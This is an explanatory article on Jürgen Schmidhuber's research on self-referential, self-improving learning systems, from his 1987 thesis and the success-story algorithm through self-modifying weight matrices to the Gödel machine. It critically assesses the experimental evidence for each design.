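# Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on machines that learn how to learn

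## The 1987 diploma thesis and the self-modifying program of 1994

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses experience to improve a learning algorithm itself, not only the solution to one task. A learning algorithm is the procedure a system uses to change itself in response to data or reward. In nearly every system in use, people write that procedure and the system cannot change it.

A student who learns Spanish words by going through a whole pack of flash cards every evening is using a learning algorithm. If she knows Italian, she will guess that an unfamiliar Spanish word means the same as its Italian lookalike. This preference for some answers over others, before she has any evidence about the word, is an inductive bias. When she notices that she forgets most cards within a week and starts to space out her repetitions, she is meta-learning. If she can also revise how she judges study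 methods, she comes close to a self-referential learner, which can read and change its own parts, including the parts that make the changes. Such a machine still has a fixed part, which is whatever people designed into it that it cannot change.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist, a scientific director of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and a professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he was joining it as chief scientific advisor and would work with its lab for recursive self-improvement (RSI). RSI is his current name for machines that also improve how they improve themselves.

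### The thesis

Schmidhuber's first work on the subject was his 62-page diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), dated 14 May 1987. It grew out of a student project in which he and two colleagues evolved programs in the language Prolog. The technique, now known as genetic programming, starts with a pool of random programs and scores each on a task. It then makes altered copies of the better programs (mutation) or exchanges pieces between them (recombination), discards the worse ones, and repeats the cycle. The programs improve, but the designers' crude rules for altering and recombining them stay the same. Schmidhuber wanted those rules to improve too.

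The premise of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* is that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning. A capable learner needs many strategies, each suited to some context and drawing on what the learner already knows. Schmidhuber thought these strategies were too rich and numerous for anyone to write down, so the system would have to learn them. Every problem then becomes at least two, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving the strategies is also a problem, hence the "meta-meta-..." in the thesis's subtitle. Schmidhuber required that the system have a representation of itself in which it could inspect and manipulate all its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure so that the manipulations would come to make sense in its environment.

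Schmidhuber credited two symbolic AI programs as sources for the thesis, CYRANO and Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which discovered rules of thumb, including rules of thumb for finding more of them. He took the rest of his methods from neural networks, associative networks and genetic algorithms. The thesis also draws connections to the psychologist Jean Piaget's model of equilibration and to von Weizsäcker's notion of pragmatic information.

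One of the thesis's two proposals, meta-evolution, applies genetic programming to itself. The bottom level is a pool of programs that attempt the task. The programs in the pool above rewrite them, replacing hand-made mutation and recombination, and earn reward according to how well the rewritten programs do. Another pool rewrites the rewriters, and so on, potentially without end. But any hierarchy on a real computer has a top level, where the programs change through operators that a person supplied. Adding another level moves this fixed part up without removing it.

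Schmidhuber came to find the stack of separate levels unnatural, and the thesis also tries to combine them into one. Its self-referential associating learning mechanisms (SALMs, and their prototype form, PSALMs) use a single language for acting on both the task and the mechanism itself. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, described the PSALMs as a first kind of meta-learning from reward. It is less clear how reward was meant to reach the right parts. The thesis's keywords include the "bucket brigade", John Holland's scheme in which rules give one another credit in exchange for the chance to act, so that a success gradually strengthens the rules that prepared it. *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's later paper on a machine that requires a proof before it changes itself, credits the thesis with "metalearning economies" that extend Holland's. Presumably these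 are the PSALMs, with rules that change other rules exchanging the same credit as the rest.

Schmidhuber implemented a simple self-referential language that could extend itself, put it under pressure to organise itself, and reported a few findings. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, he wrote that they were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference". The computers available were clearly too weak to make such cases likely in reasonable time, and he offered the work as inspiration more than as practical guidance. Compute cost about a hundred million times as much then as now, according to Schmidhuber (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, where he calls the thesis's algorithms the first concrete ones for RSI. He did specify the algorithms, but he did not show that they improve themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026),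 a July 2026 survey of the field, likewise credits the thesis with making the learning system itself the object of search, which is a fair description of the design.

Weak computers were one obstacle, but Schmidhuber wrote seven years later that the thesis had also lacked a convincing way of assigning credit across the whole system. If a machine changes the way it changes itself, and its reward rises much later, it needs a way to tell which changes to keep, and faster hardware does not provide one.

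### A program that rewrites its own probabilities

Schmidhuber (1994) proposed his answer in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, a report from November 1994 that he revised the following January. He called the method incremental self-improvement.

The machine has a row of numbered storage cells. Work cells hold data, including whatever the environment writes into them. Program cells hold instructions, and each has its own table of probabilities for instructions such as "add", "jump" and "step north". A pointer marks the current program cell. The machine draws an instruction at random from that cell's table, draws the instruction's arguments from the tables of the cells that follow, executes the instruction and moves on. At the start, every entry in every table is equal, so the machine behaves randomly.

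Two instructions, IncP and DecP, raise and lower entries in the tables. Another, GetP, copies an entry into a work cell, where the machine can compute with it. Since IncP and DecP have probabilities too, a sequence of instructions can make later changes more frequent, rarer, or more likely to affect a particular cell. The machine has no separate learning module and no hierarchy of levels. Within the limits of the machine's memory, the language is universal (it can express any computation), so in principle a sequence of its instructions can implement any learning algorithm.

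The machine has one life, during which nobody resets the environment, the work cells or the clock. The clock runs during everything the machine does, including acting, learning and checking whether the learning helped. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible before the end, which may come at an unknown time.

Before each change to a table, the machine saves the old table on a stack, together with the current time and the total reward so far. A batch of changes, which Schmidhuber calls a self-modification program, ends when the machine happens to execute an instruction called EndSelfMod. The machine does not evaluate the changes until then, which allows for rewards that arrive late and for pairs of changes that help together but would each do harm alone.

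After that, a check follows every instruction. It compares the reward per unit of time since the latest surviving batch began with the same figure for the surviving batch before it, or with the average over the whole life if there is none. If the later figure is not higher, the machine takes the saved tables off the stack and restores them, then compares again. Write $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the starting times of the batches that survive. After each check,

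$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

So a change stays only while the average reward per unit of time since that change is higher than the average since each earlier surviving change and the average over the system's whole life.

Suppose a machine at time 100 has a total reward of 60, a lifetime rate of 0.6 per step. It made change A at time 40, when its total was 12, and change B at time 80, when its total was 45. It has earned 48 in the 60 steps since A, a rate of 0.8, and 15 in the 20 steps since B, a rate of 0.75. The machine keeps A because 0.8 is above the lifetime rate, and undoes B because 0.75 is below 0.8. Although the rate since B is also above the lifetime rate, it is slightly lower than the rate between the two changes, when the machine earned 33 in 40 steps, or 0.825. If the total at time 100 had been above 61.5, the machine would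 have kept B.

All reward the machine receives after change B also counts towards the earlier change A. Schmidhuber intended this, since A may have helped lead to B. It is his solution to the credit problem that the thesis left open, and it rewards a change for making later changes better. But he concedes that the machine never has proof that a change caused the improvement that followed it, and that a useless or harmful change can survive because later, better ones make up for it. The method relies on a single experience of each change and on the assumption that what has looked useful so far will stay useful.

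### What the program could not rewrite

The report promises self-improvement "without any significant theoretical limitations", but it calls the check and the undoing, which are the main fixed part, an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy". The machine can rewrite any of its probabilities but not the standard that decides which rewrites are kept. It can delay an evaluation by waiting to execute EndSelfMod, but not forever, because no probability may fall below a small minimum and so EndSelfMod always comes up eventually. It also cannot read the entries on its own stack. Schmidhuber planned instructions for that but had not yet built them. People also chose the instruction set, the minimum probability and the reward.

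The method had several names before it became known as the success-story algorithm. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) described it most fully under that name in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They also wrote that a system does not count as a meta-learner if it improves by luck or fails to measure how early learning affects later learning. In their machine the undo rule does this measuring, so by their own standard much of what makes the system a meta-learner is in the part that people wrote.

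### Thirty variables and a maze

In the first experiment in the 1994 report, the machine had 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 time steps, it received one point for each variable whose value equalled its number, so the ideal score was 30. All the variables were then reset to zero. Only one of the 19 instructions could write to the variables, and the machine was not told which one.

Schmidhuber ran the machine for a billion time steps, about half a day on a workstation of the time, with a million reward events. With IncP and DecP switched off, the average reward was about 1.4, of which 1.0 was automatic because variable 0 is correct whenever it is zero. With them switched on, the average over the machine's whole life was about 18.7, and by the end it had reached about 23.7 and was still rising. The machine made 36,729 changes in its first million steps and undid almost all of them.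 At the end, 132 self-modification programs remained.

Progress came in bursts. The machine got 21 variables right at about step 109 million, set no new record for nearly 100 million steps, and then broke the record four times within the next 20 million. Some of the surviving changes affected how the machine modified itself. At one point, 5 of 167 stack entries had altered the probability of IncP in a single cell, and 8 had altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. Schmidhuber suggests reading such entries as learning how to learn, and they are at least consistent with that. But survival on the stack shows only that reward came faster afterwards. He did not rerun the machine with these changes blocked, which would have shown whether they mattered.

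The other task was a maze of 9 by 6 fields with a few obstacles. The machine could sense whether the four neighbouring fields were blocked and whether it stood on the goal, but not where it was. Without self-modification, it took an average of 12,637 time steps to get from start to goal. By the end of a billion steps with self-modification, the average was 79.7, including the time spent on checking and undoing, and the best trip took 22. When Schmidhuber made the sensors unreliable, learning took much longer and at one point nearly stopped for over 500 million steps, but the best trip eventually came down to 18.

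These large differences show that the program learns, but not that it learns better than an ordinary learner, because the machine in the comparison, with IncP and DecP disabled, could not change its tables and so could not learn at all. Schmidhuber did not claim otherwise. He wrote that the studies were "not designed to impress but to illustrate", and he granted that a conventional algorithm with some knowledge built in would be quicker on many toy tasks, since his machine has to search for ways of learning as well as for solutions. Two months before the report, he had tried a system that searched systematically through programs and slightly raised the probabilities of instructions that had worked, using a rule he made up himself. He says its results were more impressive at first glance, but he gave it up because he had no principled way of adjusting the probabilities. He also warns that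 a fair comparison has to allow for how much knowledge each system started with.

### The 1997 paper

Three years later, in one half of their 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues returned to that abandoned idea and added the undo rule. They started with Levin search, which tries out programs and gives each an amount of running time in proportion to its probability. They made it adaptive by raising the probabilities of a program's instructions whenever the program solved a problem. Then they ran the adaptive search with and without the success-story algorithm on a 23 by 23 maze with four successive sets of goals, each set adding a harder goal.

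Unlike in the earlier comparisons, both methods here could learn. When the probabilities carried over from one set of goals to the next, the adaptive search needed 1.82 million steps in total without the undo rule and 873,000 with it. When the experimenters reset the probabilities between sets, the totals were 1.67 million and 1.05 million. Plain Levin search, which keeps nothing from earlier problems, needed 27.8 million for the last set alone. With the undo rule, the adaptive search solved every task at every learning rate the experimenters tried, while without it the search failed at many of those rates.

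The paper describes one case of this. After goal 5, the probabilities favored the shortest program for goal 5 too strongly, and the shortest program for goal 6 required changes in three places. After some time without enough reward, the rule undid some of the recent changes, and the search for goal 6 went faster. Over a whole run with carry-over, 63 changes survived, compared with 996 without the rule.

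This is the best-controlled evidence in either paper, and it supports the fixed part. People wrote both the adaptive search and the rule that pruned it, and the learner did not change its own way of learning.

The self-modifying program itself appears in the other half. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave it five functions to learn, from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$, and moved on to a harder one as its rewards increased. After about 100 million trials it computed the last function almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials, a billion times as many. This comparison favors the program, because it worked through easier functions that people had chosen, while random search would have to find the hardest one directly. No ordinary learner was trained on the same sequence for comparison. The program used IncP's successor much more often soon after the start and much less near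 the end, when little remained to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues admit that it was quite difficult to find out how far the program had used self-modification to get better at self-modification.

In a harder task, two agents shared a space of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open a second door before either could reach the goal. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each observable situation, could not solve the task.

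That beats an ordinary learner, but it is hard to attribute the advantage to self-modification in particular. The agents could see only a small part of their surroundings, and Q-learning is not guaranteed to work when different places look the same. A program has an advantage there because its position in its own code serves as a memory. In a bigger maze in the 1997 paper, plain Levin search, which involves no self-modification, found a route after 97 million steps, while Q-learners with a restricted view had found none after a billion. Q-learning needed only about 695,000 steps when given a full view of its position. Schmidhuber and his colleagues say that their methods gain little in simple mazes where the learner can see its exact state.

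A modern test supports the same conclusion, though it is small. cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes* applies a version of the undo rule to an ordinary reward learner in a 5 by 5 maze whose goal moves three times. Over ten runs, the learner reached the goal in 83 per cent of late attempts with the rule and 70 per cent without it. A learner that started from scratch for each new goal reached it every time. The maze is so easy to relearn that little was worth carrying over, and what the learner did carry over hindered it.

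## Neural networks that change their own weights

Before he wrote the self-modifying program of 1994, Schmidhuber had explored self-reference in neural networks. A neural network passes numbers along connections, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. The weight matrix, the table of all the weights, determines what the network computes. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This provides much more guidance than waiting for reward, because calculus gives the direction in which to change every weight at once. But the rule is designed by people and is not part of the network, and the weights stay fixed after training.

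### From two networks to one

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a pair of networks. A slow network, which learns by gradient descent, reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network. These fast weights change at every step as the system runs. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) review the design, now known as a fast weight programmer, in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. The slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the system adds their outer product (every element of one list times every element of the other) to the fast weights. If the fast network later receives a similar key, it returns something close to the value. The fast weights therefore work as a large memory, since a layer of $d$ units has about $d^2$ weights. Linear Transformers, a variant of the architecture behind current language models that needs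 less computation, perform formally the same computation.

DeltaNet, a 2021 version from Schmidhuber's group, first looks up what the fast weights already return for a key and then writes only a correction. The slow weights control both steps and do not change after training. A third network could change them, and Irie and others built such a stack in 2021, but the top network's weights were still fixed. Meta-evolution in Schmidhuber's diploma thesis had the same problem, and in both cases his solution was to combine the levels into one.

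### The network of 1993

Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), merged the two networks, following a report of 1992. The result is a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other so that it can process sequences. Some of its inputs show it its own errors: wherever the training data give a target for an output, an input unit receives the target minus the actual output one step later. Every connection has a binary address. One group of units produces the address of a weight to read, and a special input then receives that weight. Another group, $mod$, produces the address of a weight to change, and a unit called $\Delta$ sets the size of the change:

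$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\!\left(\lVert adr(w_{ij}) - mod(t)\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $w_{ij}(t)$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ at time $t$, and $adr(w_{ij})$ is its address. The function $g$ is 1 when the distance is zero and falls to almost zero a short distance away. If there are eight connections, an address has three bits. If the $mod$ units then produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the squared distance is 0.03 to address 101 and 0.83 to the next closest addresses. With a narrow $g$, the weight at 101 changes by nearly the whole of $\Delta$ and the others hardly change. The connections that lead to the $mod$ units also have addresses, so the network can change how it modifies its own weights.

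The network has far more connections than units, so it cannot have one output unit for each weight. Instead, it gives each connection a binary address, which lets 14 units pick out any of 10,000 connections.

Gradient descent trains only the weights the network has at the start of a sequence. After each sequence, it adjusts them to reduce the total error over all the steps. During the sequence, the network may change its weights in ways quite unlike gradient descent, and training favors such changes if they lower the error.

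Training such a network takes a lot of memory and computation, because each current weight depends on all the initial ones and the training procedure has to track every such dependence. For $n$ connections, it needs storage of order $n^2$ and, at each time step, computing time of order $n^2 \log n$. A network of only about 100 units can have 10,000 connections, which would require about 100 million stored numbers and on the order of a billion operations per step. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, settings that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. He called the design a thought experiment and reported no tests of it.

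In a companion paper, *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, Schmidhuber (1993) wrote that "there is no way of making everything adaptive." The system must not be able to change the "basic rule of the game", which is to prefer algorithms that lead to good results. The equations for reading and writing weights are also hard-wired.

In the same paper he made what he called a major criticism of his own training method. At the end of each sequence, the system essentially throws away the weights the network has given itself and goes back to the initial weights. Whatever the network learned about learning is lost, except for what gradient descent puts into those initial weights. He suggested comparing the final weights with the best found so far and keeping them if they did better. The 1994 program, with its undo rule, did something similar within a single life.

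### The matrix of 2022

Few if any practical studies of such networks appeared for almost thirty years. A 2022 design by Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues replaces addresses with keys. Schmidhuber had partly anticipated this in the companion paper, where he remarked that he could not set one of his own synapses to a chosen value, but could perhaps affect synapses indirectly by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate with each other.

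At each step, a matrix $W$ receives an input $x$ and produces four things: an answer $y$, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a learning rate $\beta$. It then updates itself:

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,\bigl(W\phi(q) - W\phi(k)\bigr)\otimes \phi(k).$$

The function $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, $\sigma$ maps $\beta$ to a number between 0 and 1, and $\otimes$ is the outer product. $W\phi(k)$ and $W\phi(q)$ are the matrix's current outputs for the key and the query. The update moves the output for the key towards the output for the query, so the matrix supplies its own training target, training input and step size.

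For example, suppose one row of $W$ is (0.4, 0), with $\phi(k)$ = (0.5, 0.5), $\phi(q)$ = (0.75, 0.25) and $\sigma(\beta)$ = 0.5. The row returns 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the query. Multiplying the difference, 0.1, by $\sigma(\beta)$ and $\phi(k)$ gives (0.025, 0.025), and adding this to the row gives (0.425, 0.025). The new row returns 0.225 for the key, a quarter of the way from 0.2 to 0.3.

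The rows of the weight matrix that produce the key, the query and the learning rate change by the same formula as the rows that produce the answer. DeltaNet uses nearly the same update, but its key, value, query and learning rate all come from slow weights that stay fixed. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating the effect of self-reference.

Irie and colleagues made that comparison first on few-shot learning, where a system sees a few labelled pictures from each of five unfamiliar classes and then classifies another picture. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs. In a harder test, the system received a stream of Omniglot characters, guessed each one and got the correct label one step later. The stream then switched to Mini-ImageNet without warning. Finally, they trained agents on six ProcGen video games at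 once and tested them on new levels, which ProcGen generates automatically.

| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class (% correct) | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class (% correct) | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class (% correct) | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet after the switch from Omniglot (% correct) | 50.4 | 53.3 |
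| Six ProcGen games, unseen levels (normalized score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The gain from self-reference is small. On a single task there is none, and with five examples per class the self-referential matrix does slightly worse. Its largest gain is 2.9 points after the switch, where one would hope to see an advantage because the system has to adapt to a new kind of data. The advantage also grows with more examples. Both systems are at chance on the first picture of each class, but by the tenth the self-referential matrix scores 58.0 per cent and the other system 54.8. In the games, the difference of 1.4 is smaller than the spread among the nine test scores behind each average (about 1.8), and DeltaNet was slightly ahead on the training levels.

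Changing weights at all made a bigger difference. With self-modification switched off, the matrix scored 15.3 on the unseen levels. It scored 16.1 when the experimenters wiped its changes every 50 steps, so it evidently used changes built up over longer stretches. In the game Bigfish, the self-modifying agent scored 9.0 and the one without self-modification scored 4.7. But DeltaNet, which also changes weights while it runs, gets most of this benefit without self-reference and is faster, at 2,300 steps per second in the games against 1,700.

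The learning rates that the matrix set for itself in the games stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could have been anywhere from 0 to 1. Irie and colleagues could not conclude much from these numbers, and a nearly constant learning rate does not rule out clever use of keys and queries. Still, it is little evidence that the matrix was revising how it learns. The researchers say that their tests do not measure self-improvement, and that nothing guarantees that a network's changes to itself will preserve the objective it was trained for.

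The self-referential matrix showed a clearer advantage over DeltaNet in a later comparison, which tested recognition of simple formal languages, such as strings made up only of an even number of a's. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 100 per cent for the matrix on every language. DeltaNet scored zero on two of them and failed one of the two tests of parity, which require determining whether a count is odd or even. But a long short-term memory network, the recurrent design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, also got everything right, and it does not modify its own weights. Behrouz and colleagues attribute such results to nonlinear recurrence, which the self-referential matrix shares with some networks that are not self-referential.

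### Learning not to forget

Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget how to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have written many algorithms to prevent it. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tried to have a self-referential matrix learn such an algorithm instead.

In training, the matrix reads examples of task A and then examples of task B, changing itself as it goes. Call its state after the first batch $W_A$ and its state after both $W_{A,B}$. Gradient descent adjusts the initial weights to minimize

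$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A)\;-\;\log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{A,B})\;-\;\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{A,B}),$$

where $p(y \mid x; W)$ is the probability that the network in state $W$ gives to the correct label $y$ for a new picture $x$. The first two terms reward learning each task when it comes. The last one rewards still knowing A after learning B.

Without the last term, the matrix's accuracy on the first task was about 20 per cent after the second task, which is chance for five classes. In one training run, it first learned to handle Omniglot tasks and retained them well, but about 2,800 steps in, when it began to manage Mini-ImageNet tasks too, it started to lose the earlier task. With the last term, it retained the first task. The matrix learned its own method of retaining tasks, but only because people had included retention in the objective.

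Split-MNIST, a standard test, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents them one pair at a time. In the easier version, the learner has to say which member of its pair a digit is. Learning without Forgetting, the best of the hand-designed methods compared, scored 71.0 per cent, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered earlier, scored 58.9. The matrix scored 72.2 after training on other images and 84.5 after further training on sequences of five tasks. In the harder version, where the learner has to name the digit out of all ten, elastic weight consolidation scored 19.8 per cent and the matrix scored 84.3.

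These margins are large, but the matrix had already been trained on sequences of other image tasks. GeMCL, which also uses meta-learning, is a fairer comparison and scored 63.8 and 79.0. None of the methods compared stored old examples for retraining.

The strongest current methods start with a large network already trained on images. Two of them, L2P and DualPrompt, score 83.9 and 86.5 per cent on the Split-CIFAR100 test. Irie and colleagues added their self-referential layers to a similar pre-trained network and scored 68.3 per cent on a reduced version of the test, with half the tasks and two classes in each. The figures are not directly comparable, but this score is well below the others even though the test was easier. On one of the five tasks, the system reached only 67.6 per cent even when that task was tested alone, where guessing would give 50. The learned algorithm does not generalize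 well to images unlike those it was trained on, and Irie and colleagues propose training it on more varied data.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from self-reference. Irie and colleagues note that the same objective could train any network that processes sequences. They tried to work out what algorithm the matrix had learned, but found it very hard to interpret. The part of the system that processes images could not modify itself. They built a version in which it could, but it ran too slowly for experiments.

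### Larger models and a stability problem

The Nested Learning paper, which comes mostly from Google, applies the idea to language models. Behrouz and colleagues describe a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. Their architecture, Hope, includes a self-modifying memory made of several small networks. One stores content, and others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and the rate at which old content fades. Each network also generates the target for its own update, as in the 2022 matrix. Ordinary training sets each network's initial state, and the projection that produces queries stays fixed while the model runs. To keep training fast, the model processes text in chunks. Within a chunk, the keys, values and learning rates are computed from the networks' state at the start of that chunk, so a change in how the model learns takes effect only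 in the next one.

With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8 for Titans, its predecessor without self-modification, and 53.4 for a standard Transformer. Hope also adds a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds, so this comparison alone does not show that self-modification caused the improvement. Tests that changed one component at a time are more informative. Accuracy fell from 58.1 to 55.1 per cent when Behrouz and colleagues held fixed the part that produces values, to 56.9 when they held fixed the part that produces keys, and to 57.3 when they removed the chain of memory blocks. They give one figure per variant and no measure of spread, but this is the best evidence so far that self-modification helps in a language model. The paper's results on learning new classes and new languages in succession are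 not evidence for or against self-modification, because those experiments added the memory blocks to pre-trained models and left out the self-modifying part.

Memories that control their own updates can also grow uncontrollably. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *VisionHOPE*, when they built an image-recognition network on the same principle. Each update in their network multiplies a memory by a factor that depends on the key $k$, the value $v$, the learning rate $\eta$ and the share of old content retained, $\alpha$. With single numbers in place of matrices, the factor is $\alpha - \eta k(2k - v)$. If $\alpha$ = 0.9, $k$ = 1, $v$ = −1 and $\eta$ = 1, the factor is −2.1, so the memory more than doubles in size and changes sign. The enlarged memories then help to produce the next key, value and learning rate, which can make the memories grow even more.

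Peng and colleagues therefore limit the step, making it smaller the greater the gap between key and value and the more old content the memory retains. In the example, the limit cuts $\eta$ from 1 to about 0.05, and the factor becomes 0.75. They prove that with this limit and a second one on the retained content, no memory can grow beyond its initial size. Training broke down early without the first limit, but removing the second made no difference to accuracy.

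The stabilized network classified 82.3 per cent of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. It classified 81.7 per cent correctly when Peng and colleagues fixed the parts that produce keys, values, learning rate and retention, so that only the stored content could change. Self-modification therefore raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, but this gain required people to add a rule that the network cannot change.

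### Removing the outer training

The main objection to calling these systems self-improving is that gradient descent, a learning algorithm designed by people, still trains the initial weights in all of them. A self-referential matrix runs a learning algorithm that nobody wrote, but gradient descent found that algorithm, and the initial weights stop improving once training ends. In the 2022 game experiments, for instance, the matrix returned to its initial weights after every episode.

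In 2021, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber built a network out of many copies of one small recurrent network, all sharing the same weights, and trained it to act as a learning rule. The rule worked on image sets not used in training, but an outer optimizer still had to find the shared weights. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), they dropped that optimizer. Their networks modify themselves as they run, and the system gives more computing time to those that perform better, a scheme they call fitness monotonic execution. The system solved classic control tasks and bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. These are very small problems compared with the image tasks used for the self-referential matrix that year. People still supplied the measure of performance and the rule for allocating computing time.

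*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) also does without gradient descent. A hypernetwork generates weights for a neural network. Here, each hypernetwork generates the weights of a controller, which attempts a task. It also generates random changes to a copy of itself, and the changed copy becomes its offspring. The hypernetworks whose controllers score best become the parents of the next generation. This is close to what Schmidhuber wanted in 1987, when he set out to replace hand-designed mutation with a method that could itself improve.

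In one test, the controllers had to balance a pole on a moving cart. After 600 generations the experimenters swapped left and right, and 400 generations later they swapped them back. The populations returned to near-optimal performance within a few generations. When controlling a simulated four-legged walker, the populations reduced their own mutation rates once they had found promising solutions.

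Much of the system is still fixed, including selection by score, limits on the size of weights and changes, and a final layer of random weights that never changes. This layer avoids the counting problem from 1993. An ordinary output layer would have more weights than outputs, so it could not produce a change for each of its own weights. Pedersen and colleagues also add a little noise to every offspring, which the hypernetworks cannot switch off. Without this noise, a hypernetwork that had set its own mutation rate to zero could not raise it again.

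## The Gödel machine and the self-rewriting programs that followed

In the systems described so far, a rule written by people decides which changes last, whether that rule is gradient descent, a comparison of reward rates, or selection by score. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that could rewrite even that rule, and he refined the design until 2006. Unlike the success-story algorithm, which relied on reward statistics, the Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change will help. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

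### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One, the problem solver, interacts with the environment and can use any existing learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it would be useful. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

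People supply the axioms from which the machine's proofs start. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the memory contains at the start (including the searcher's own code), what people know about the environment, and the utility function, which is usually the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. A program can contain a full description of itself, as programs that print their own code do. The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof as a theorem. This lets it run a piece of code and reason from the result, which is sometimes faster than deducing what the code would do.

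The first searcher applies Levin search to "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. In round $i$ it runs every technique whose probability $P$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P$ steps. If the first rewrite keeps this searcher, Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver of 2002 can speed up later searches by spending half the time on extensions of the most recent successful technique.

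### What the machine has to prove

The machine switches to new code once it has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility and $t_1$ is a moment slightly in the future, since checking the proof takes time. If the machine does not switch, it carries on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites and making them. The right-hand side therefore already covers every rewrite that the searcher would find later.

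Suppose 50 tasks remain and utility counts the computing steps saved. Rewrite A takes 10 steps to install and saves 1 step per task, so it gains 40 steps compared with never changing anything. But suppose the searcher will find rewrite B after 5 more tasks, whether or not the machine installs A. B also takes 10 steps to install and saves 3 per task compared with the original code. Waiting for B saves 45 × 3 − 10 = 125 steps. Installing A now and B later saves 5 − 10 + 125 = 120, so the target theorem is false and the machine should not install A. If the searcher will find B only after 20 tasks, waiting saves 80 steps and installing A first saves 90, so the theorem is true and the machine may switch to A if it can prove the theorem.

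Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for whatever the searcher would produce later. A proof about one rewrite must also account for all the later rewrites it leads to. In his view, this collapses all the "meta-levels" into one, which he had wanted since his diploma thesis.

"Global" has a limited meaning here because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would go on to find. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. The example also shows how much information the machine may need, since the right decision about A depends on when its own searcher will find B. Schmidhuber points out that the machine does not have to calculate either utility, only prove which is higher. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine may obviously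 be worth the moment needed to make the change.

The Gödel machine has a smaller fixed part than any of his earlier designs. Only the hardware is fixed, including the clock and the memory reserved for inputs, and all the software can be rewritten. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. In a world where repeating one action forever earns the most reward, it may delete its proof searcher. Every rewrite must still follow from axioms and a utility function that people wrote.

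### Axioms, unprovable improvements and time

Axioms can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world. If one of them states that a lever will always give a reward, the machine may rewrite itself into a program that only presses the lever, and then have no proof searcher left when the lever breaks. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about formal proof in an uncertain world by saying that axioms can describe uncertainty using ordinary probability theory. People can therefore state their assumptions formally, but the assumptions may still be false.

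Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful, and others because the proofs would exceed its time or memory. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either." This is the weakest of his replies, because engineers routinely adopt improvements they have tested but not proved, as his own 1994 program did.

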